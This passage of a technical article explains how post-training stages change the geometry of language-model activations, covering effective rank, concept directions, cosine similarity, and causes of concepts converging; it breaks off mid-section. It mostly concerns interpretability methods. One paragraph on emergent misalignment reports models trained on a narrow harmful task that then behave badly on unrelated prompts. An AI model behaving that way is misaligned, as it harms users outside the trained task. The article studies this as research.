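# How post-training changes the diversity of internal representations in language models

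## Post-training, internal representations and the meanings of diversity

A large language model learns in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The result, called the base model, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, known as an instruct model or chat model. This changes both what the model writes and its internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Concepts that a base model keeps apart, such as theft and deceit, might come to have similar representations in the instruct model. This would matter for safety tools that detect or adjust a concept inside a model, because they work only if the concept has a distinct representation. Experiments on how post-training changes the diversity of representations have produced conflicting results,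 partly because researchers use "diversity" for several quantities that don't necessarily change together.

### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vector it received and passes the sum on. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final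 token's activation by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measure that activation at the last layer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, sample tokens from throughout the text and measure their activations layer by layer. They also give every version of a model the same 12,000 prompts and answers, because if each version wrote its own answers, a change in the text could be mistaken for a change in the representation.

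### What each stage optimises

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset. An answer has $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to $y_t$. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and the prompt's own tokens are usually left out of the sum. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced a drop in performance to software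 that averaged the loss within small groups of examples. They switched to a plain sum so that every token counts equally, which gives long answers more weight than short ones.

Preference optimisation works on pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$, a person or another model has marked the answer $y_w$ as better than the answer $y_l$. The older method trains a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ on such pairs. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible model under the older objective has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid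 x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ turns the reward into $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison between two answers to the same prompt needs only the difference of their rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

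The margin $m_\theta$ is how much more strongly the new model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than the reference model does. $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of marked pairs, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a whole answer, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. The reference is normally the SFT model, because the pairs ideally come from that model's own answers. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while both become less probable. Lambert and colleagues use a variant that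 divides the log-probabilities of each answer by its length, to counter the usual preference for long answers.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big],$$

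where $v(x,y)$ is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. For a school mathematics problem the program extracts the last number and compares it with the solution. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, which allows larger departures from the starting model, and they score each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. They also included ordinary chat, where a second language model grades the answer between 0 and 1. "Verifiable" therefore describes only part of their last stage.

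These objectives all score the probabilities of answers and have no term for activations, so changes to the internal representations are by-products. Representations that yield the same probabilities have the same loss, however they are arranged. The formulas alone don't determine whether concepts converge, so this has to be measured, preferably after each stage.

### Two pipelines with a checkpoint after every stage

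Most companies release only a base model and a finished instruct model. The Allen Institute for AI has published the saved weights, or checkpoints, after each stage of post-training for two model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Olmo 3 has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and its pretraining data are also public. It has a Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct line, which answers directly. The table gives the number of prompts or pairs in each stage for the smallest models.

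| | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Think model after SFT |
| SFT | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |
| DPO | 271,409 | 200,000 | 259,922 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 | 104,869 | 171,950 |

As the table shows, Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a model that has already been through one round of SFT, so a comparison between the base model and the Instruct checkpoint after SFT covers two rounds and more than four million examples. Ettinger and colleagues chose this starting point because it raised the average score of a trial version from 44.5 to 47.8. The developers also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of the base model's pretraining. Differences between the base and instruct models in this family may therefore be smaller than they would be if the base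 model had been trained on raw text alone.

The stages also differ in content more than one would expect from their names. In the Think line of Olmo 3, the preferred answers in DPO all come from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The model therefore learns the contrast between a strong and a weak model, which is somewhat different from learning human preferences. In Tülu 3 70B, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 during the RLVR stage, so the model's outputs barely changed, and a small internal change would be unsurprising.

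When DPO always follows SFT, it is also hard to tell the effect of DPO from the effect of coming second. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B through post-training. In Apertus, reinforcement learning comes before DPO. Olmo 3 also has an RL-Zero line, in which reinforcement learning is applied directly to the base model, without SFT. Comparing these models can help separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its position, but only to a limited extent because the models differ in many other ways.

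### Directions and features

To find out how a model represents a concept, researchers commonly collect two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without it. Requests for help with a theft might stand against requests for help with a lawful purchase. They run both sets through the model, record the activation $h(x)$ at one layer and token for every prompt $x$, average within each set and subtract:

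$$d_c=\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{x\in P_c}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N_c|}\sum_{x\in N_c}h(x).$$

$P_c$ is the set with the concept $c$, $N_c$ the set without it, and $d_c$ the concept direction. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common on average but keeps every other systematic difference. If the theft prompts are also longer or ruder, the direction also reflects length and rudeness.

With two directions in hand, one can ask how close they lie. Cosine similarity answers that with the angle between them, whatever their lengths:

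$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, which makes a value of 0.5 look like strong evidence of kinship.

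Directions for theft and deceit may be similar only because both were computed by subtracting the same neutral average. Suppose the average activations for theft, deceit and neutral prompts have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Subtracting the neutral average from the other two gives directions with a cosine of exactly 0.5, because the three averages form an equilateral triangle. The change in cosine between the base and instruct models on the same prompts is more informative than the cosine in either model alone, though a longer neutral average in the instruct model would also raise the cosine.

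A sparse autoencoder starts without any list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

The first step computes a list $f$ of feature strengths, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second adds up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its strength, to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. The autoencoder learns the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$. In the basic version, training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$, which keeps the reconstruction close to $h$ and most strengths at zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two. The dictionary usually has many times more features than the activation has dimensions. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest.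 The method suits the hypothesis that post-training adds one shared feature to many concepts, since that feature could appear as a single dictionary entry active on all of them. However, a dictionary trained on the base model may fit the instruct model less well, and a feature added by post-training might have no entry.

### Four quantities called diversity

One meaning of diversity is the number of dimensions that a set of activations in effect uses. Take $n$ activations with $d$ entries each, subtract their average, and compute the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along $d$ perpendicular directions, and $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$. The effective rank is

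$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

It runs from 1, when all the variance lies along a single direction, to $d$, when the variance is the same along every direction. Li and colleagues call it RankMe, after *RankMe* (2022), a paper on self-supervised learning that used the rank of a model's representations to predict performance on later tasks without any labels. Liu and colleagues divide by $d$, so their values are fractions. They report it alongside the participation ratio,

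$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which responds more to the few largest variances, while effective rank gives more weight to the long tail of small ones.

If activations vary along ten directions, each with variance 1, effective rank and the participation ratio are both 10. If one variance then rises to 10, that direction holds 10/19 of the total and each of the other nine holds 1/19. Effective rank drops to about 5.7 and the participation ratio to $19^2/109$, about 3.3, although the other nine directions vary exactly as much as before. Effective rank can therefore fall because one direction grew, even if no other direction shrank. A version of the effective rank formula that uses the square roots of the variances gives about 9.0 for the same activations, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version. Li and colleagues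 add a related measure, $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$, which is the exponent from fitting the ordered variances to a power law $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper decline and fewer dimensions in effective use.

A direction's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. Li and colleagues found that removing the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on a set of science questions only from 0.970 to 0.966, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155. Much of the information the model uses therefore lies in directions that contribute little to the total variance, and a concept can be represented there with little effect on the effective rank.

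Diversity can also mean the angles between concept directions, which is closest to the question of whether concepts have converged. The usual summary is the average cosine over all pairs of concepts. This is easy to confuse with the average cosine between raw activations, which measures anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point the same way whatever the input. For example, adding $(3,3)$ to the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.96 but leaves the difference between them unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore compute the average cosine both before and after subtracting the mean.

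Diversity can also mean how well a classifier tells concepts apart. The standard tool is a linear probe, which learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ and predicts that a concept is present when $w\cdot h+b>0$. Diversity is then the probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen. This accuracy depends on the distance between groups of activations relative to the scatter within them, so two concepts' directions can converge in angle while the model still distinguishes the concepts. For example, the endpoints of two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart. If the activations scatter around those endpoints with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is about nine standard deviations wide and a probe would almost never err.

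Output diversity, finally, concerns how much a model's answers vary. One can count distinct answers to the same prompt or compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities. For problems with checkable answers, Li and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $N$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

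If one of 512 sampled answers is correct, pass@1 is about 0.2% and pass@256 is 50%, so large values of $k$ give a model credit for solutions it finds only rarely. Pass@k does not directly measure variety, since a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 100% at every $k$. Output diversity can fall without any change in the activations. For example, if two candidate tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the more likely one has a probability of 73%. Doubling the output matrix doubles the scores and raises that probability to 88%.

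One more measure often appears beside these, although it tracks change and not diversity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two checkpoints on the same texts. Let $H$ and $H'$ hold their activations, one row per text or token, with the average row subtracted from each matrix. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,H')=\frac{\|H^\top H'\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\,\|H'^\top H'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations differ by at most a rotation and an overall change of scale. A low value shows that something has been rearranged, but concepts moving apart can lower CKA just as concepts moving together can.

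### Rising rank and converging concepts

The measures can disagree on a single set of activations. For example, a ten-dimensional model might represent two concepts, A and B, each present in half of the texts and independent of the other. In the base model, their directions are at right angles and have length 2, so the variance along each is 1. Of the eight remaining dimensions, one has variance 10 and seven have variance 1. This is the earlier uneven case, with an effective rank of 5.7.

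Suppose that post-training shrinks the dominant variance from 10 to 1 and tilts the directions for A and B towards each other by 15 degrees each. The angle between them falls from 90 to 60 degrees, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. The variances in the plane of A and B become 1.5 and 0.5, and those in the other eight dimensions are now all 1. The effective rank rises to 9.7, so by that measure the representations are far more diverse, even though the directions for A and B are much closer together. A linear probe would detect A and B perfectly both before and after post-training, because their directions still differ and, in this example, all the unrelated variation lies in other dimensions.

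A study that finds a higher effective rank after SFT therefore does not contradict one that finds higher cosines between moral concepts.

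## Explanations for rising similarity between concepts

When the directions for theft and deceit are closer together in an instruct model than in its base model, post-training may have added a shared component to both, removed part of what distinguished them, or changed only the representations of the neutral prompts that researchers subtract from both. All three changes can produce the same cosine similarity, but changing the measurement or the training data should affect it differently in each case.

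### The shared feature hypothesis

Suppose post-training adds one component to many concepts. Each concept direction is then

$$v_i=g+u_i,$$

where $g$ is the shared feature and $u_i$ is the part specific to concept $i$. The dot product of two directions has four terms:

$$v_i\cdot v_j=\|g\|^2+g\cdot u_j+u_i\cdot g+u_i\cdot u_j.$$

If the specific parts are unrelated, meaning at right angles to each other and to $g$, only $\|g\|^2$ remains. If they also have the same length $\|u\|$, every direction has squared length $\|g\|^2+\|u\|^2$ by Pythagoras's theorem, and

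$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\|u\|^2}.$$

With $\|u\|=1$, a shared feature of length 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, a length of 1 gives 0.5, and a length of 2 gives 0.8. Every pair of concepts gets the same cosine, even if the two are unrelated.

The cosine depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. It rises from 0.2 to 0.5 if the length of $g$ doubles from 0.5 to 1, but also if $g$ stays at 0.5 and the specific parts shrink from 1 to 0.5. The difference between two directions is $v_i-v_j=u_i-u_j$, which doesn't contain $g$. If $g$ grows, the concepts therefore stay as far apart as before and a probe can still distinguish them, whereas halving the specific parts also halves the distance between the concepts. A study has to report the lengths of its directions as well as their cosines to show which happened.

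The hypothesis also requires $g$ to be more active on prompts with the concept than on neutral ones, because a feature equally active on both cancels in the subtraction. The assistant persona, an obvious candidate for $g$, may not meet this condition. Post-training teaches the model to answer as a single character, and researchers have found a direction for it, the Assistant Axis, but the character presumably answers neutral prompts too. The persona would count as a shared feature only if the concept prompts changed how active it was.

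A signal that a topic is sensitive would not cancel out, since ordinary requests don't trigger it. It could make moral and harmful concepts more similar, but is unlikely to do the same for everyday ones such as furniture and weather. The shared feature could also be a style of response. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) found that a direction computed from unsafe and safe answers contains components related to refusal, and that removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. So a direction that researchers label as a topic may partly represent how the model replies.

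Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a shared style among directions for mathematical concepts such as rings and metric spaces. Gangloff steered a model by adding these directions to its activations as it wrote. At high strength, 94% of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Random directions did not have this effect. The common part of the directions apparently represents the style of a mathematical derivation, regardless of the concept.

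Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, come closest to proposing the additive model. They suggest that Olmo 3 7B has a general harm component alongside structure specific to each kind of harm. However, they found that most of this structure was already present early in pretraining, so the shared component doesn't come mainly from post-training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety fine-tuning moved the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones with distinct meanings. This resembles $g$ plus $u_i$, but it describes how activations moved during training, not the angles between concepts.

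### Shifts of all activations and the chat template

Post-training could also add the same vector $b$ to every activation, whatever the prompt. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses a model of this kind, in which an activation is

$$x_i=f+b+n_i,$$

where $f$ represents the behaviour that a set of texts has in common, $b$ is an offset present in all activations, and $n_i$ is noise. Averaging over the texts removes most of the noise but leaves $f+b$, and $b$ can be large.

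*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each vocabulary token in two models, then finds the centre of those averages. In GPT-2, the centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. By the last layer, a typical token's average is only 0.3 times as far from the centre as the centre is from the origin. If the tokens' deviations from the centre are unrelated, the cosine between two typical tokens' averages is $1/(1+0.3^2)$, or about 0.92. The same formula gives about 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma 2, where the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7. GPT-2 had no post-training, so a high cosine between raw activations does not show that a model has been post-trained.

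When researchers subtract the neutral average to compute a concept direction, any uniform shift in the activations cancels out. Growing anisotropy can therefore explain why raw activations become more similar, but not why concept directions do.

Post-training seems to produce a large shift of this kind. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on 200 harmful requests. Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation at the last token of each request from the instruct model's, then counted how many dimensions held 95% of the change. Averaged over layers, the count was between 12 and 17, and it rose to between 76 and 80 after Nakamura subtracted the average change. One direction therefore accounted for most of the change, and harmless prompts moved along it too.

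Nakamura also subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the change on harmful ones. The main direction of what remained had a cosine of 0.50 to 0.86 with the model's refusal direction, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 before the subtraction. Some of this agreement follows from how the two are calculated. The refusal direction is the instruct model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, and the average corrected change is that direction minus the base model's equivalent. Still, the result shows that a shift common to all prompts can easily hide a change specific to one concept.

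These figures come from prompts in the same format for both models. Researchers normally give an instruct model its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and give the base model plain text. With that mismatch, the number of dimensions was 2.0 to 3.9 times as high, so the formatting made the change look more varied than it was.

The chat template could instead raise the cosines between concepts. Any constant effect of the template cancels, because the instruct model receives it with both concept and neutral prompts. But many studies measure activations at the last token, and the template makes that token a marker that is identical for every prompt and comes just before the answer. Activations there may reflect the coming response more and the topic less, which could make concepts look more similar even if post-training had changed nothing. Giving both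 models the same template removes this difference, although the base model may have had little or no training on the markers.

### Concepts that call for the same response

Theft and deceit might also converge because the instruct model refuses requests for help with either. Liu and colleagues mention a related effect in classifiers called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When a classifier continues to train after it fits its training data, its activations for examples of the same class become almost identical, while the average activations of the classes spread out evenly around their common centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of these averages, measured from that centre, approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1 for two classes and about −0.11 for ten.

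If the response acts as the class, concepts that call for the same response should merge, while those that call for different responses should move apart. A refusal signal added to otherwise intact concepts would be a shared feature in the earlier sense. In a true merger, the parts specific to each concept shrink, so concepts such as theft and deceit become harder to distinguish with a probe.

The analogy with neural collapse has limits. A classifier only has to output a label, so it can discard everything else about an example. A language model often has to mention the topic even when it refuses, and it still has to give different answers to requests for a history of theft and a definition of deceit. Post-training also usually makes only a few passes over its data, while neural collapse occurs in the final phase of long training. Partial merging of concepts near the start of the answer is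 therefore more plausible than a general loss of distinctions between them.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that directions for harmfulness vary between categories of risk, while directions for refusal are more consistent. Models therefore represent the response more uniformly than the topic, but they still distinguish between topics.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* reports, based on experiments that removed selected weights, that models depend on a compact set of weights to write many kinds of harmful text. This set is more compressed in aligned models than in unaligned ones, which supports the idea that alignment can merge mechanisms. However, the finding concerns the production of harmful text, and a model could use the same weights to produce several kinds while representing them separately.

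Similar behaviour doesn't always come with a shared direction. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, a draft posted on a forum, compares six such models and reports several independent directions with no common core. The models came from different training methods and research groups, so this is weaker evidence about concepts within a single model.

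### Repeated updates and narrow data

Liu and colleagues suggest another mechanism. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the activation for prompt $x$ by approximately $J(x)\Delta\theta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of the activation's derivatives with respect to the weights. If successive stages of training push activations along the same few directions, variance builds up along those directions and changes little along others.

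The simplest case has a single direction $w$, along which training moves each activation by an amount $a(x)$. If the average amount is $a_i$ for prompts with concept $i$ and $a_0$ for neutral prompts, the concept direction changes from $v_i$ to

$$v_i+(a_i-a_0)\,w.$$

When $a_i$ is about the same for many concepts and differs from $a_0$, those concepts gain a shared feature, $g=(a-a_0)w$, where $a$ is their common amount. Repeated updates may therefore produce a shared feature. If every prompt moves by the same amount, $a=a_0$ and $g$ is zero. So even fine-tuning that amounts to adding one learned vector, a possibility that *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) investigates, need not make concepts more similar.

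When training uses several update directions, the average cosine can be misleading. If training adds a large mixture of the same $k$ directions to each concept, and the mixtures are unrelated, some pairs of concepts become similar and others become opposed. Typical cosines have a size of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four directions, but their average stays near zero. A study of reused updates should therefore also report the spread of the cosines.

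Narrow training data could have similar effects. If nearly all the example answers are polite, well-organised explanations, training does little to maintain distinctions that matter only in other kinds of text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to the same prompt are already very similar after SFT, with the average cosine between them above 0.7 for most prompts, and that DPO and RLVR raise it only modestly. The paper considers whether SFT or its data creates this similarity, or whether SFT exposes patterns that the base model already had. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras follow three versions of Olmo 3 to separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. Both studies measure outputs, so neither shows that narrow data brings concept directions together.

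*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracks the directions for seven concepts while models learn new tasks. RLVR largely preserves the directions, while SFT shifts and compresses several of them. The changes under SFT are significant for refusal and power-seeking, but the directions for stereotypes and coordination stay comparatively stable. A generic feature added to every concept would probably have affected them more evenly. However, compression here refers to how well a concept separates from its own contrast, which can change without any two concepts moving closer together.

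Liu and colleagues also describe a procedure that could test the role of the data. They mix 5, 10 or 20% general data or data from earlier stages into each new stage while keeping the total number of tokens fixed, which makes the data broader without adding training. If narrow data makes concepts more similar, the cosines between them should rise less with the mixture than without it.

### Similarity created by the baseline

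Concepts can also look similar only because researchers subtract the same neutral average, or baseline, from all of them. The earlier example of theft and deceit gave a cosine of 0.5 for three averages of equal length at right angles to one another. More generally, let the averages for the two concepts have length $r$ and the neutral average $m_N$ length $s$, still at right angles. Only $\|m_N\|^2=s^2$ remains in the dot product of the two concept directions, and each direction has squared length $r^2+s^2$, so the cosine is

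$$\frac{s^2}{r^2+s^2}.$$

This is the additive formula again, with $g=-m_N$. Both directions contain a shared component, but it comes from the neutral prompts, not the concepts. Post-training could also change the cosine by changing only this component. If $s$ grew from $r$ to $1.5r$ while the averages for the two concepts stayed the same, the cosine would rise from 0.5 to 0.69.

A broader baseline reduces the problem. The average of $k$ unrelated neutral topics, each with length $r$, has squared length $r^2/k$, so the cosine drops to $1/(k+1)$. That is 0.5 for one topic, 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a baseline of 100 unrelated words for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, with the same prompt wording for both. The mean cosine between concepts was 0.032, close to what the formula predicts, but the standard deviation was 0.281, about 20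 times as large as for random vectors with the same number of dimensions. Random vectors in about 13 dimensions would have a similar spread. Many concepts were therefore strongly related or opposed, even though the average cosine was near zero.

Gangloff measured the effect on real concepts, using texts about 136 mathematical concepts and activations at layer 16 of several models. In R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the mean cosine between concept directions was 0.80 with a baseline of texts on subjects such as history and cooking, and 0.73 with a baseline of general mathematics. It was 0.00 when Gangloff instead subtracted the average over all the concepts. The zero follows from the construction, but removing the shared component also revealed differences between the concepts that it had hidden. The new directions distinguished a concept's broader category from an unrelated concept with an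 AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the general mathematics baseline. AUC is the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one.

The same study also compares a model before and after further training. With the general mathematics baseline, the mean cosine was 0.79 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.73 in R1-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek produced from it by training on reasoning. In the additive model, the shared part went from about 1.9 to 1.6 times the length of the specific parts. The similarity between concepts therefore fell slightly instead of rising, but this is only one pair of models, and the training was aimed at reasoning rather than ordinary assistance.

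### Shared vocabulary and sampling noise

Prompts about different concepts may share words and sentence structure that neutral prompts lack. Requests for help with crimes, for example, often begin with "How can I" and contain words such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for some kinds of harm were already similar at the first checkpoint, before the model could have learned anything about harm. They attribute this similarity to shared words or structure.

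Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, saw a similar effect in steering vectors that a neural network generated for another model. When the network received both a description of the concept and the prompt to be steered, vectors for different concepts were partly similar, which they attribute to common prompt templates and linguistic structure. The similarity was much weaker when the network received only the description.

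As a check, Gangloff computed the same similarities from word counts, without a language model, and found that word statistics captured the relations between mathematical concepts at least as well as the concept directions did. After Gangloff removed the part that word statistics explain, the directions retained no information about how closely two concepts were related. Shared vocabulary can therefore produce high cosines in both the base and the instruct model. But because both models process the same texts, shared vocabulary can explain a rise from base to instruct only if post-training also changes how strongly the activations reflect those words.

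Small samples create similarity too. The average over $n$ prompts has a random error with an expected squared length of $\varepsilon^2=\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance of single activations from their true mean. Two concept directions computed from the same neutral sample share its error. If the true directions are at right angles and have length $\delta$, the measured cosine is approximately

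$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2+2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is ten times $\delta^2$, the cosine is about 0.33 with ten prompts in each set and 0.01 with a thousand. If the concepts don't differ from the neutral prompts at all, the cosine is 0.5. With a separate neutral sample for each concept, the errors are no longer correlated, and noise moves the cosine towards zero instead.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) uses samples this small. It derives directions for 55 kinds of harm from ten prompts each, with ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the safe baseline. It trains probes instead of subtracting averages, so the formula applies only loosely, but the probes still share the baseline's topic and sampling error.

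### What each explanation predicts

Five changes to the experiment help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can centre the activations by subtracting their mean over all prompts, or remove $g$ from the concept directions. They can also give both models the same prompt format, use a different neutral topic for each concept, or train on broader data.

A fair test estimates $g$ from some concepts and removes it from others. If $g$ is instead estimated as the average of all the concept directions, subtracting it makes the similarity disappear whatever its cause. When the $n$ vectors left after subtraction have equal length, their mean cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.17 for seven concepts.

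Using a different neutral topic for each concept works because the subtracted averages then have nothing in common. In the example with three averages at right angles, the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0. If both concepts also contain a real shared feature of length $r$, the cosine falls only from 0.67 to 0.33. The topics must differ in content, because two samples from the same collection of neutral prompts have nearly the same average.

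The table shows how similarity should change if each explanation is correct. Similarity here means similarity between concept directions, except for a shift of all activations, where it means similarity between raw activations.

| Explanation | Centre activations | Remove $g$ | Match prompt format | Use different neutral topics | Broaden training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | No change | Falls for all pairs | No change | Falls partly | Falls only if the narrow data produced $g$ |
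| Shift of all activations | Disappears | No change | Falls if the format caused the shift | No change | No clear prediction |
| Merging by response | No change | Remains among concepts with the same response | No change | Falls partly | Depends on the responses taught |
| Repeated updates | No change | Remains if there are several update directions | No change | Falls partly | Falls if the updates become more varied |
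| Narrow data | No change | No clear prediction | No change | Falls partly | Falls |
| Chat template | No change | No clear prediction | Falls | Falls partly | No change |
| Shared baseline | No change | Falls for all pairs | No change | Disappears | No clear prediction |
| Shared vocabulary | No change | Remains among concepts with similar wording | No change | Falls partly | No clear prediction |
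| Sampling noise | No change | Falls for all pairs | No change | Disappears | No clear prediction |

Researchers can distinguish a shared feature from a shared baseline by using different neutral topics. Removing $g$ can't separate them, because it should lower the cosine for every pair under either explanation. To distinguish a shared feature from merging, researchers can train a model to answer requests about one concept and refuse those about another. If merging explains the similarity, the two concepts should move apart, whereas a general sensitivity signal could remain in both.

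No published study appears to have tested the shared feature hypothesis directly. A direct test would require computing concept directions in a base model and its instruct version, with the same prompt format and different neutral topics. Researchers could then estimate $g$ from one group of concepts and check whether removing $g$ cancels the rise in cosine similarity among the rest.

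## Two studies of effective rank that disagree

Li et al. and Liu et al. both followed models through several stages of post-training and measured effective rank, the number of dimensions that a set of activations in effect uses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it in Li et al.'s study but lowered it in Liu et al.'s. Both studies use the same formula, so the disagreement must come from the models, the training, the choice of activations or chance. It can't come from the effective rank of the weights, which *GRRR* (2026) found to be almost unchanged by post-training.

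### A rise and a fall in Tülu 3.1 8B

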